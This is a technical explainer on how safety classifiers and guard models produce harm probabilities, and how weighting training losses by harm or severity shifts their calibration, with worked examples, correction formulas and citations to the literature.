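# Does weighting safety classifiers by harm severity destroy their calibration?

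## Probabilities, thresholds and harm weights in safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores the harmfulness of a user's prompt, a language model's answer or an action the model takes as an agent. The term covers guard models, which are language models adapted to moderation, as well as smaller monitors and the classifiers behind refusals. If a score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the item or passes it to a person.

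Missing a request for help with a nerve agent is much worse than turning away a chemistry student. To miss fewer harmful requests, some developers weight errors on harmful examples more heavily in training than errors on benign ones. But the people who oversee an AI system may also want a score of 0.2 to mean that about one in five requests with that score is harmful, and it is not obvious that one classifier can meet both goals.

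### How a guard model yields a probability

A typical guard model is a language model that classifies by generating text. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The guard receives a user's prompt, alone or with the answer to it, and generates a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", it then generates a category of harm.

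The label alone carries no probability, but one step earlier there is something to work with. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the logits z of the two label tokens and renormalise them, so that the two resulting numbers sum to one:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

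If the logit is 3.0 for "safe" and 1.6 for "unsafe", the probability of harm, p, is about 0.20. It depends only on the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, here −1.4, which equals the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1−p)). Wang and Li's system compares p with a threshold that an administrator can change, with presets at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

The renormalisation ignores the probabilities of all other tokens. A model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.04 and "safe" 0.16, and spreads the remaining 0.80 over unrelated words, also gets p = 0.20. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the same two-token formula for models that read images and text, and keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control.

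Other classifiers return scores without generating text. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built *Iris Content Guard* to review logged conversations. It returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm, and the highest is the overall score. (Even if all 14 were exact probabilities, the highest would tend to understate the chance that a conversation violates at least one category.) *Shieldstral* (2026) turns moderation into a yes/no question about a piece of content and returns a single continuous score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes, small models that take the monitored model's internal activations as input. All these designs produce a number between 0 and 1. That number can be read as a probability only if it matches how often the items that receive it turn out to be harmful.

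### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The prevalence, the share of harmful items in the traffic, is 1%. The conversations fall into five groups, and the monitor cannot tell conversations in the same group apart. Two classifiers, A and B, score the groups as follows.

| Group | Conversations | Harmful | Observed frequency | Score from A | Score from B |
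|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 600 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 250 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the condition as P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s, which means that among the items that receive the score s, a fraction s must be positive. Classifier A meets this condition in every row, while classifier B does not meet it in any.

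Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful items above benign ones, whatever their numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, with ties counting half. A and B both put the five groups in the right order, so they have the same AUC, 0.943. A third classifier that gave all 100 harmful conversations 0.4 and all 9,900 benign ones 0.3 would have a perfect AUC of 1, but its scores would be badly wrong as probabilities. Conversely, a classifier that gives every conversation 0.01 has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use this "climatological forecast" to illustrate that calibration alone does not guarantee usefulness.

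Scores rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort them into bins. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the bin's average score, and a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The method comes from meteorology. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of rain forecasts from 1920, in which forecasters gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain 15 times. It rained 8 of those times, or 53%, which is slightly above the diagonal. All five of B's points would lie below the diagonal.

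Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |observed frequency − average score|

For A it is zero and for B about 0.123, most of which comes from the 9,000 conversations in group 1.

ECE can miss a systematic overstatement of harm when it is computed, as Liu and colleagues and many others do, on the model's confidence in whichever label it predicts. A score of 0.1 for harm then counts as a confidence of 0.9 in "safe". Imagine 100 items with a score of 0.1, of which 2 are harmful, and another 100 with a score of 0.9, of which 82 are harmful. Both scores overstate harm by 0.08. But when the items are grouped by confidence, all 200 fall in one bin at 0.9, the predicted label is right for 98 + 82 = 180 of them, and the ECE is zero. Computing ECE on the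 probability of harm is therefore the safer choice when harm weights are used.

### Losses that reward true probabilities

A classifier is trained on labels, harmful or benign, not true probabilities. It can learn probabilities from these labels only if the loss, the penalty that training minimises, is lowest on average when the classifier gives the true probability. The two main losses are log loss, also known as cross-entropy, and the Brier score. If p is the probability the classifier gives that an item is harmful, log loss is −ln p for a harmful item and −ln(1−p) for a benign one. The Brier score is the squared difference between p and the label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. For a harmful conversation, p = 0.8 gives a log loss of 0.22 and a Brier score of 0.04, while p = 0.01 gives 4.61 and 0.98. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but log loss grows without limit as p approaches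 0 for a harmful item or 1 for a benign one. Forecasting sites use the same rules to grade people. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule.

Both are proper losses, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the definition for scores that a forecaster maximises, and call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For log loss the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability that an item is harmful, which is to say the share of harmful items among all those that look the same to the classifier. If the model reports p, the expected loss is

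L(p) = −q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p)

The derivative, −q/p + (1−q)/(1−p), is negative when p < q, zero at p = q and positive when p > q, so the average loss is lowest at p = q. With q = 0.2, the average loss is 0.500 for a report of 0.2, 0.545 for a report of 0.1 and 0.693 for a report of 0.5.

Some sensible-looking losses are not minimized by predicting the true probability. One example is the absolute difference between the predicted probability p and the label. If the true probability is 0.2, predicting 0.2 gives an average loss of 0.32, while predicting 0 gives 0.20. Training on this loss would push every score to 0 or 1.

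Silva Filho and colleagues describe how the expected value of a proper loss splits into a calibration part, which comes from miscalibration, and a refinement part, which comes from giving the same score to harmful and benign items. In the table above, A has a Brier score of 0.0058, all of it refinement loss. B has a score of 0.0271, made up of the same 0.0058 plus 0.0213 from miscalibration.

A proper loss has its expected minimum at the true probabilities, but a model trained on finite data may not reach that minimum or stay calibrated on new traffic. All nine guard models that Liu and colleagues measured had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%.

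### From costs to an action threshold

With a true probability in hand, the choice of action is simple arithmetic. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost 20, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking an item with probability p of harm then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and allowing it has an expected cost of 20p. Blocking is cheaper when

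1 − p < 20p, that is, when p > 1/21 ≈ 0.048

The action threshold is the weight given to a false alarm divided by the sum of the weights given to a false alarm and a missed harm. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are weighted equally. If a missed harm is weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 5%, so an overseer should block a conversation with a 6% chance of harm even though it is probably innocent.

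In the running example, with A's scores, the rule blocks groups 3, 4 and 5, which contain 400 conversations, 85 of them harmful. The 315 false alarms count 1 each and the 15 misses count 20 each, for a weighted total of 615. Also blocking group 2 would raise the total to 1,089, and leaving group 3 unblocked would raise it to 680. A threshold of 0.5 would block only group 5, for a total of 1,210. If the overseer applies the same 0.048 threshold to B's scores, the monitor blocks all 10,000 conversations and the total is 9,900, even though B ranks exactly as well as A.

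The threshold contains no term for prevalence, because a calibrated p already reflects it, but it does depend on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If an overseer decides that a miss is only 5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6 and the monitor stops blocking group 3, with no retraining. This ratio can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment. Similarly, a harm 200 times as bad as a false alarm should have a threshold of 1/201, or about 0.005.

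How much calibration an overseer needs depends on who reads the scores. An automatic blocker only has to put each item on the right side of one threshold, and Flores and colleagues point out that calibration at that threshold is enough. Even if a model is badly calibrated, a developer with labelled data can find a workable threshold by trial. *PAM* (2025) reports doing this for two sizes of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, where thresholds of 0.14 and 0.17 gave the best F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. A threshold found this way suits one mix of traffic and one weighting of false positives against false negatives, and the developer has to find a new one when either changes.

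A review team depends more on the ranking, because its reading time is limited. Ovalle and colleagues compared models at a false-alarm limit of 5%, which in the running example would put up to 495 benign conversations in the queue. At that limit, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 46.6%, although their F1 scores at default settings were almost equal (88.8% and 88.5%). The reasoning models' scores clustered near 0 and 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat 0.5 as a starting point and choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

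An auditor who wants to know how many harmful conversations pass through a system, or whether the number has risen since last month, needs the probabilities themselves and can add them up. A's scores sum to 100, the true number of harmful conversations, but B's sum to about 1,330, and changing the threshold does not correct B's total.

### Three ways to put severity into training

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades answers on a four-level scale that combines severity and likelihood, so "High" can mean a severe harm or a moderate one that is very likely. This is reasonable for summarising failures, but a developer who used these grades as training weights would count likelihood twice, once in the weights and once in the labels.

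Developers can leave severity out of the training loss. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on plain cross-entropy and used error weights only to choose the threshold: 5 for misses, 2 for false alarms on security questions that resemble attacks, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. Because these weights multiply error rates, a single miss can still count for more than a single false alarm on ordinary traffic. At a prevalence of 1%, one percentage point of false alarms is 99 out of every 10,000 conversations and one percentage point of misses is 1, so weights of 50 and 5 make each miss count about ten times as much as each false alarm. *LionGuard 2* (2025) instead predicts severity, with separate outputs for a lower and a higher level of harm and equal weights in the loss.

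Where developers do weight the loss, each training example i receives a factor w_i:

Loss = −Σ w_i × (y_i ln p_i + (1−y_i) ln(1−p_i))

Here y_i is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a benign one. Benign examples usually keep a weight of 1, and the schemes differ in how finely they vary the weights of harmful examples.

A safety classifier can be trained with the same weight on every harmful example. With a weight of 20, the 100 harmful conversations in the running example would count as 2,000 in training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier of this kind that filters a language model's training text. Because examples with a safety score above zero were rare, its developers multiplied the loss on each of them by one factor. They favoured values that caught more unsafe text, even though this lowered F1 somewhat.

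A developer might weight each category by severity, giving harassment a weight of 5 and weapons a weight of 100. Published category weights mostly follow rarity instead. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) classifies terrorist attacks by type and weights each hijacking about 136 times as heavily as each bombing because hijackings are much rarer. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) balances the four actions that its guard can recommend, so that 989 training requests labeled "review" carry the same total weight as 5,951 labeled "allow". A factor of 20 has the same effect on the loss whether it reflects rarity or severity.

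Weights can be set for each example, so that two harmful items of the same category can count differently. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which trains a language model to judge safety-critical aviation messages, multiplies the loss by 2.0 for samples at its "extreme" level, 1.5 for "critical", 1.0 for "high" and 0.7 for correct messages. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) computes a continuous weight from the estimated probabilities that a case is critical, neutral or non-critical. Both papers train models that generate text, but the same method can be used to train a classifier. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) apply it to toxic comments, with weights that depend on how far annotators agree. A comment that all ten annotators call toxic gets a weight of ln 11, about 2.4, and one that splits them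 six to four gets about 0.34. These weights measure how clear-cut a case is, not how much harm it would do.

The proof that expected log loss is lowest when the score equals the true probability assumed that every example has equal weight. An overseer who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm can use that ratio to set the threshold, which doesn't affect the proof. Alternatively, a developer can weight the loss by that ratio. Does a score of 0.2 then still mean that one in five conversations with that score is harmful? If not, can the true share be calculated from the score?

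## What a single harm weight does to the reported probability

If a classifier is trained with a weight of 20 on harmful examples, and training reaches the minimum of its loss, then about one in 81 conversations with a score of 0.2 is harmful, rather than one in five. An overseer who knows the weight can calculate this rate from the score with one line of arithmetic, as long as a few assumptions about the training hold.

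### Deriving the shift

Let p be the true probability that an item is harmful, and q the score that the classifier gives it. (The proof for the unweighted loss used these two letters the other way round.) If harmful examples have weight w and benign ones have weight 1, the expected log loss is

L(q) = −wp ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q)

The factor w in the first term is the only difference from the unweighted loss. The derivative with respect to q is −wp/q + (1−p)/(1−q), which is negative when q is small and positive when q is large. It is zero when wp(1−q) = (1−p)q, and solving this for q gives the score with the lowest expected loss:

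q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1 this is just p. With a larger w, q is higher than p, except that 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1. The effect is simpler in odds. Dividing q by 1−q gives

q/(1−q) = w × p/(1−p)

so the weight multiplies the odds of harm by w. On the log-odds scale it adds a constant:

ln(q/(1−q)) = ln(p/(1−p)) + ln w

For w = 20 the constant is about 3.0 for every item. For the guard model whose logit for "unsafe" was 1.4 below its logit for "safe", training with a weight of 20 would move the difference from −1.4 to about 1.6, and the score from 0.20 to 0.83.

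| True probability p | Odds of harm | Odds × 20 | Score q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.168 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 1.05 | 0.513 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 0.952 |

The inflation is proportionally larger when p is small. The score is about 17 times p at p = 0.01, but less than twice p at p = 0.5. The absolute gap is widest at p ≈ 0.18, where the score is about 0.82.

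The Brier score gives the same result as log loss. Its weighted expected value is wp(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which is minimized at the same q. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) proves the result for every differentiable strictly proper loss, and the formula closely matched the scores of the paper's chest X-ray classifiers.

### What survives and what is lost

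Because q rises whenever p rises, the weight does not change the ranking. In the running example of 10,000 conversations, a classifier identical to A except for a weight of 20 would give the five groups scores of 0.020, 0.168, 0.561, 0.896 and 0.988. Its AUC would still be 0.943, and a review team reading from the top of the queue would see the same conversations in the same order.

Thresholding the weighted score at 0.5 also still gives the best decision for the chosen weight. The score is 0.5 when wp = 1−p, or p = 1/(w+1). For w = 20 that is 1/21, the action threshold when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who weights the loss by 20 and leaves the threshold at its default of 0.5 therefore blocks groups 3, 4 and 5, which is the best choice at that ratio. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) presents rebalancing for this purpose,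 as a way to adapt learning algorithms that use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

But the guarantee covers only that one threshold. Similarly, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a 2018 survey, recommends rebalancing in general only for classification at a given threshold, not for unbiased probability estimates. If a miss is only 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on p is 1/6 and the matching threshold on the weighted score is 0.8. In general, if a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the correct threshold on the weighted score is w/(w+c), which an overseer cannot find without knowing w.

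An auditor who estimates the number of harmful conversations by adding up the weighted scores would get about 557, when only 100 are harmful. Dividing by 5.57 would correct this month's total but not next month's if the traffic changed, because the inflation depends on the mix of conversations. Another 600 conversations like those in group 2 would add 6 harmful ones and raise the sum by 101, while another 50 like those in group 5 would add 40 harmful ones and raise it by only 49.

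The way back to p is to divide the odds by w. In terms of the score itself,

p = q / (q + w(1−q))

A score of 0.833 gives 0.833/(0.833 + 20 × 0.167), or about 0.2, as in the table. For a guard model, subtracting ln 20 from the "unsafe" logit before renormalising has the same effect. This is also safer, because the weight pushes high probabilities close together near 1. If a system logs scores to two decimals, an entry of 0.99 can mean anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which inverts to anything from 0.77 to 0.91.

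### Counting the harm twice

Suppose the developer gives an overseer the weighted classifier without mentioning the weight of 20. The overseer judges a miss to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm and sets the threshold at 1/21, using a cost rule that assumes the scores are probabilities. A score of 1/21 has odds of 1/20, and dividing by the weight gives true odds of 1/400. The system therefore blocks everything above p = 1/401, or about 0.0025, as though a miss were 400 times as bad as a false alarm, because the ratio of 20 has been applied in both the loss and the threshold.

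In the running example, the error adds group 2 to the blocked conversations. The monitor then catches 6 more harmful conversations but raises 594 more false alarms. At the overseer's ratio, catching those 6 conversations is worth only 120 false alarms.

The mistake is easy to make because both people acted sensibly on what they knew. It is even easier to make when the weight had nothing to do with severity. For example, the documentation for PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss*, a log loss with an optional weight on positive examples, suggests setting that weight to the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones, which is 99 at a prevalence of 1%. If an overseer then applies the 1/21 threshold, the monitor blocks any conversation with p of at least 1/1,981. Even group 1 is above that, so the monitor blocks all 10,000 conversations.

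If the threshold stays at 0.5, a weight of 99 puts the cutoff at p = 1/100, which is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Ling and Sheng mention using the ratio of harmless to harmful training examples as the weight when nobody has stated how bad each error is. For a safety classifier, the relative badness of a miss would then depend on how rare harmful traffic was in the training set.

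### Weighting as a change in the class mix

Giving harmful examples a weight of 20 has the same effect on the loss as including each one 20 times in the training set, because the loss is a sum over examples. PyTorch's documentation describes its weight for positive examples the same way. With 100 positive examples and a weight of 3, the loss acts as if there were 300.

In the running example, the 100 harmful conversations become 2,000, while the benign ones stay at 9,900, so the prevalence in training rises from 1% to 16.8%. Group 2 now holds 120 harmful copies and 594 benign conversations, so its harmful share is 120/714, or 0.168, which is the score the shift formula gives for p = 0.01. A classifier that trains on the enlarged set with an ordinary unweighted loss is perfectly calibrated for that set, but its probabilities are too high for real traffic. Keeping all the original harmful conversations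 and a random twentieth of the benign ones produces the same mix.

Elkan proved the general rule in 2001. Suppose a learning algorithm decides at threshold t₀ and the costs call for a threshold of t. The developer should then multiply the number of benign examples by

[t/(1−t)] × [(1−t₀)/t₀]

With t = 1/21 and t₀ = 0.5, the factor is 1/20. Elkan adds that a developer can apply the factor as a weight if the algorithm accepts weights, or delete or duplicate examples if it doesn't.

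For the reverse journey, from scores to probabilities, the literature offers correction formulas that look different from the inverse above. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from Bayes' rule. They multiply the score for each class by that class's share in real traffic, divide by its share in training, and rescale so that the results sum to one. In the running example the factor for "harmful" is 0.01/0.168 = 0.0595 and the factor for "benign" is 0.99/0.832 = 1.19. The second is 20 times the first, so the corrected score is

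0.0595q / (0.0595q + 1.19(1−q)) = q / (q + 20(1−q))

*When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) uses β for the probability that undersampling keeps a benign example. Its correction, p = βq/(βq − q + 1), also reduces to the inverse when β = 1/w. Caplin and colleagues instead use β for the weight on the positive class, with the two class weights summing to one. A weight of 20 is therefore β = 1/20 in Dal Pozzolo et al. and β = 20/21 in Caplin et al.

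| Work | What β stands for | β when w = 20 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Pozzolo and colleagues | share of benign examples kept | 1/20 | βq / (βq − q + 1) |
| Caplin and colleagues | weight on harmful examples, out of a total of 1 | 20/21 | (1−β)q / (β + (1−2β)q) |

Both corrections turn 0.833 into 0.2. Caplin and colleagues compare their correction with the same undersampling formula, which they take from another 2015 paper, *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, by Dal Pozzolo, Caelen, Johnson and Bontempi. Caplin and colleagues describe the formula's one parameter as the ratio of positive to negative examples in the dataset. That ratio equals the share of benign examples kept only if the developer deletes benign examples until the two classes are the same size. In the running example, the ratio is 1/99, but the developer kept 1/20 of the benign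 examples. Using 1/99 in the correction would turn 0.833 into 0.048 instead of 0.2.

Each such change multiplies the odds, so the combined effect is the product of the individual factors. Suppose a fifth of a training set is harmful, compared with 1% of real traffic, and the developer also applies a harm weight of 20. The class mix alone inflates the odds by a factor of about 25, and the weight raises that to 495. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a probability of about one in six. Correcting only for the weight leaves the odds about 25 times too high.

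To correct for the class mix, Saerens and colleagues assume that the items within each class look the same in training as in real traffic. Correcting for a weight does not require this assumption. The assumption holds if developers select examples by label alone, but it can easily fail in safety datasets. A developer who fills the benign half with near misses, such as homework questions about toxins, has selected by content, and no single factor can correct for that.

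Methods with the same expected loss can still produce different models after finite training. Deleting 95% of the benign examples leaves less data to learn from, which increases variance, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues weigh that increase against any benefit. Duplicating examples risks overfitting, according to earlier work on sampling with replacement that Ling and Sheng cite. Caplin and colleagues therefore allow that the formula might work well on the model from one procedure but not on the model from the other.

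### When the inverse is exact

The inverse works only if the weight is known and is the same for every harmful example. An error in the weight puts the recovered odds off by the same factor. If the true weight was 20 and the overseer believes it was 10, a score of 0.833 converts to a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.2. If harassment had a weight of 5 and weapons had a weight of 100, no single w would be correct for both.

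The derivation also relied on training finding the best score for each item. This is usually justified by assuming a model of unlimited flexibility, but the inverse requires only a weaker condition, which Caplin and colleagues call loss calibration. A classifier is loss-calibrated if, for every score it uses, moving all the items with that score to some other score would not lower the weighted loss. They prove that the inverse returns calibrated probabilities exactly when this condition holds. The probability p is then the harmful share among items with the same score, so the model doesn't need complete information about each item. A classifier can therefore meet the condition even if it discriminates poorly, and being powerful doesn't guarantee that it will.

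Training limits are one cause of failure. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (Goto, 2026) studies boosted decision trees, which build up a score from many small corrections. Some developers cap the size of each correction to keep training stable. Goto proves that the overall shift cannot exceed the number of rounds times the learning rate times the cap. With 60 rounds, a learning rate of 0.05 and a cap of 0.3, the shift can be at most 0.9, but a weight of 20 should produce a shift of 3.0. If the shift reaches 0.9, an item with a true probability of 0.2 scores 0.38. Applying the inverse for w = 20 turns this into 0.03, so the overseer would have done better to leave the score uncorrected.

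Without a cap, Goto's trees came close to the predicted shift where it could be measured. On data about 24 bank products, it could be measured for five, and the median shift was 98% of ln w. For the other 19, some scores were so high that the computer stored them as exactly 1.0, and undoing the weighting leaves 1.0 unchanged whatever the weight. But Goto's weights ran into the millions, while a harm weight of 20 moves the log-odds by only 3. Single-precision numbers do not round to 1.0 until the log-odds reach about 17, so saturation should be a minor problem at a weight of 20 unless the classifier is already extremely overconfident.

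A different problem, which may be more serious for guard models, is that harm weights can lose their effect in large neural networks. If a network can fit every training label perfectly, each p in the training set is effectively 0 or 1, and the shift formula leaves those values unchanged for any w. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this in practice. Weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but when a network could separate the classes, the effect faded over further passes through the data. Batch normalisation and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

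The inverse correction isn't dependable either. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found, in experiments on small photographs, that L2 regularisation restored the influence of the weights in one two-class task but not when the weights were meant to offset class imbalance. If the weight has had no lasting effect on a network, the inverse corrects for a shift that never happened and turns a calibrated score of 0.5 into 0.048. The weight in the training script is therefore only a first guess at the shift, which a developer can check against labelled traffic.

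## What happens when the weight varies with severity

When harmful examples have different weights, an overseer can no longer undo the weighting by dividing the odds by a single number. The score depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and an overseer who sees only the score cannot separate the two.

### The score mixes probability with severity

Take all the items that look the same to the classifier, and suppose that a share p of them is harmful. Each harmful item has a weight equal to its own severity, and each benign item has a weight of 1. The loss is a sum over examples, so only the average severity of the harmful items affects it. Call this average m. If nine out of ten harmful items have a severity of 1 and the tenth has a severity of 41, m is 5. The expected log loss for a score q is

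L(q) = −pm ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q)

This is the loss for a fixed weight with m in place of w, so the best score is

q = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The formula looks familiar, but m can now change from one item to the next.

| Item | Probability p | Expected severity m | Score q | Expected harm pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild category | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mild category | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mild category | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
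| Severe category | 0.05 | 50 | 0.72 | 2.5 |
| Severe category | 0.10 | 50 | 0.85 | 5.0 |

A fixed weight never changes the ranking, but severity weights can reverse it. The mild item with a 30% chance of harm scores 0.30, while the severe item with a 5% chance scores 0.72. With 1,000 items of each kind, ranking by true probability would give an AUC of 0.72, while ranking by the weighted score would give 0.28, which is worse than chance.

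For an automatic blocker this may be fine. The score is above 0.5 exactly when pm is greater than 1−p, which is when allowing the item has a higher expected cost than blocking it. Scott (2011) proves in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* that this also holds approximately for imperfect classifiers. As the weighted log loss approaches its minimum, so does the expected cost of the decisions, provided very large costs are rare enough.

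Scott's example is a charity that pays $0.32 to mail each request for a donation. Suppose one person has a 5% chance of giving $6.40 and another has a 1% chance of giving $32. On average each gives what the letter costs, and with Scott's weights both score 0.5. The charity can use the scores to decide whom to write to, but not to estimate how many people will reply.

The weighted score does not even rank items by expected harm. The odds of the score are pm/(1−p), and dividing by 1−p favours items that are almost certainly harmful. In the table, the mild item at p = 0.90 scores higher than the severe item at p = 0.10, although the severe item has more than five times the expected harm.

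To recover the probability from a score, an overseer has to use the fixed-weight inverse with the item's own m in place of w. A score of 0.72 means a probability of 0.72 if m is 1, 0.34 if m is 5 and 0.05 if m is 50. Knowing the training weights is not enough to determine m, because m is the average weight of the harmful items that resemble this one, and their severities may differ.

### Why pooled recalibration hides the problem

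A developer who doesn't know m could try to learn the correction from labelled traffic by replacing each score with the observed frequency of harm among items with that score. Suppose half the items that score 0.72 are mild, with p = 0.72, and half are severe, with p = 0.05. The observed frequency is about 0.39, so the mapping turns 0.72 into 0.39 for all of them.

The new score passes every ordinary calibration test, because about 39% of the items scored 0.39 are harmful. But it is wrong for every item, at about half the true probability for the mild ones and nearly eight times the true probability for the severe ones.

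The error can also make decisions worse. If missing a mild harm is exactly as bad as a false alarm, the action threshold for mild items is 0.5. The raw score of 0.72 correctly led the system to block the item. After recalibration, the item scores 0.39 and the system allows it. The mapping also depends on the mix of traffic. If severe-category traffic triples, the observed frequency at this score falls to about 0.22, even though no item has become less likely to be harmful.

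*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this kind of error grouping loss. Its example is a classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer. The classifier is calibrated if 60% of the group have cancer, even if everybody in one half has it and only 20% of the other half do. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among items with the same score. In the safety example it is 0.112, out of a total Brier score of 0.237 after recalibration. Grouping loss is part of the refinement loss, so no remapping of the scores can remove it.

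Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the items that share a score into regions and compare how often the label is positive in each. This gives a lower bound because it misses differences within a region. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, especially when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to the confidence of language models. A classifier can therefore have grouping loss without any harm weights, but severity weights add a predictable source of it, which a developer can look for by drawing a separate reliability diagram for each harm category.

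### Weights that depend only on the input

Severity weights distort the score because they apply to harmful examples and not to benign ones. Suppose instead that every example about chemical weapons has a weight of 50, whether it is a request for a recipe or a question from a chemistry student. The expected loss for one of these items is then

L(q) = 50 × [−p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q)]

The factor of 50 multiplies the whole expression, so it does not move the minimum, which stays at q = p. More generally, if the harmful items that look alike have an average weight of m₁ and the benign ones have an average weight of m₀, Scott's result gives

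q/(1−q) = (m₁/m₀) × p/(1−p)

Only the ratio of the two averages matters. With weights that depend on the input alone, the ratio is 1.

In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) reaches the same conclusion for training sets that over-represent some examples. If the chance of selecting an example depends only on the input, the probability of each label given the input is the same in the sample as in the population. If it depends only on the label, the class mix changes, and a developer can correct for that. If it depends on both, Zadrozny holds that a classifier cannot learn the right mapping from the sample without extra information about what determined the selection. When harmful examples are weighted by severity, the weight depends on both.

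Zadrozny also tested how selection by input affects real learning methods. In a dataset about adults, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. For logistic regression, the extra error from this biased sample shrank as the sample grew. For naive Bayes, which wrongly treats the input features as independent within each class, the error rose with more data. These results measure error rates, not calibration, but they show that the guarantee depends on how the classifier learns. Log loss is safer because it directly fits the probability of the label given the input.

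The classifier must also be able to detect whatever determines the weight. Suppose a small probe cannot distinguish a mild topic with p = 0.30 from a severe topic with p = 0.05, and the data contains equal numbers of each. Without weights, the probe gives every item the average, 0.175. With input weights of 1 for the mild topic and 50 for the severe one, it gives every item 0.055, which is close to right for the severe topic but far too low for the mild one.

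Input-only weights require a category that benign items can also have, and many safety datasets don't provide one. Ovalle and colleagues label safe conversations as negative in all 14 of their categories, so a harmless question about nerve agents has the same labels as a cake recipe. A developer would have to add a topic label that doesn't depend on harm.

An automatic topic labeller can easily make the weights depend on the harm label again. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which presents a guard model that also grades severity, used GPT-4o to sort requests into topics, with a prompt that encouraged it to choose "Others" for neutral or unclear requests. That was reasonable for the paper's purpose, but it would be a problem for input-only weights. If half the benign questions about chemical weapons ended up under "Others" with a weight of 1, the average benign weight would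 fall from 50 to 25.5, and an item with p = 0.05 would score 0.094. If all of them did, it would score 0.72 again.

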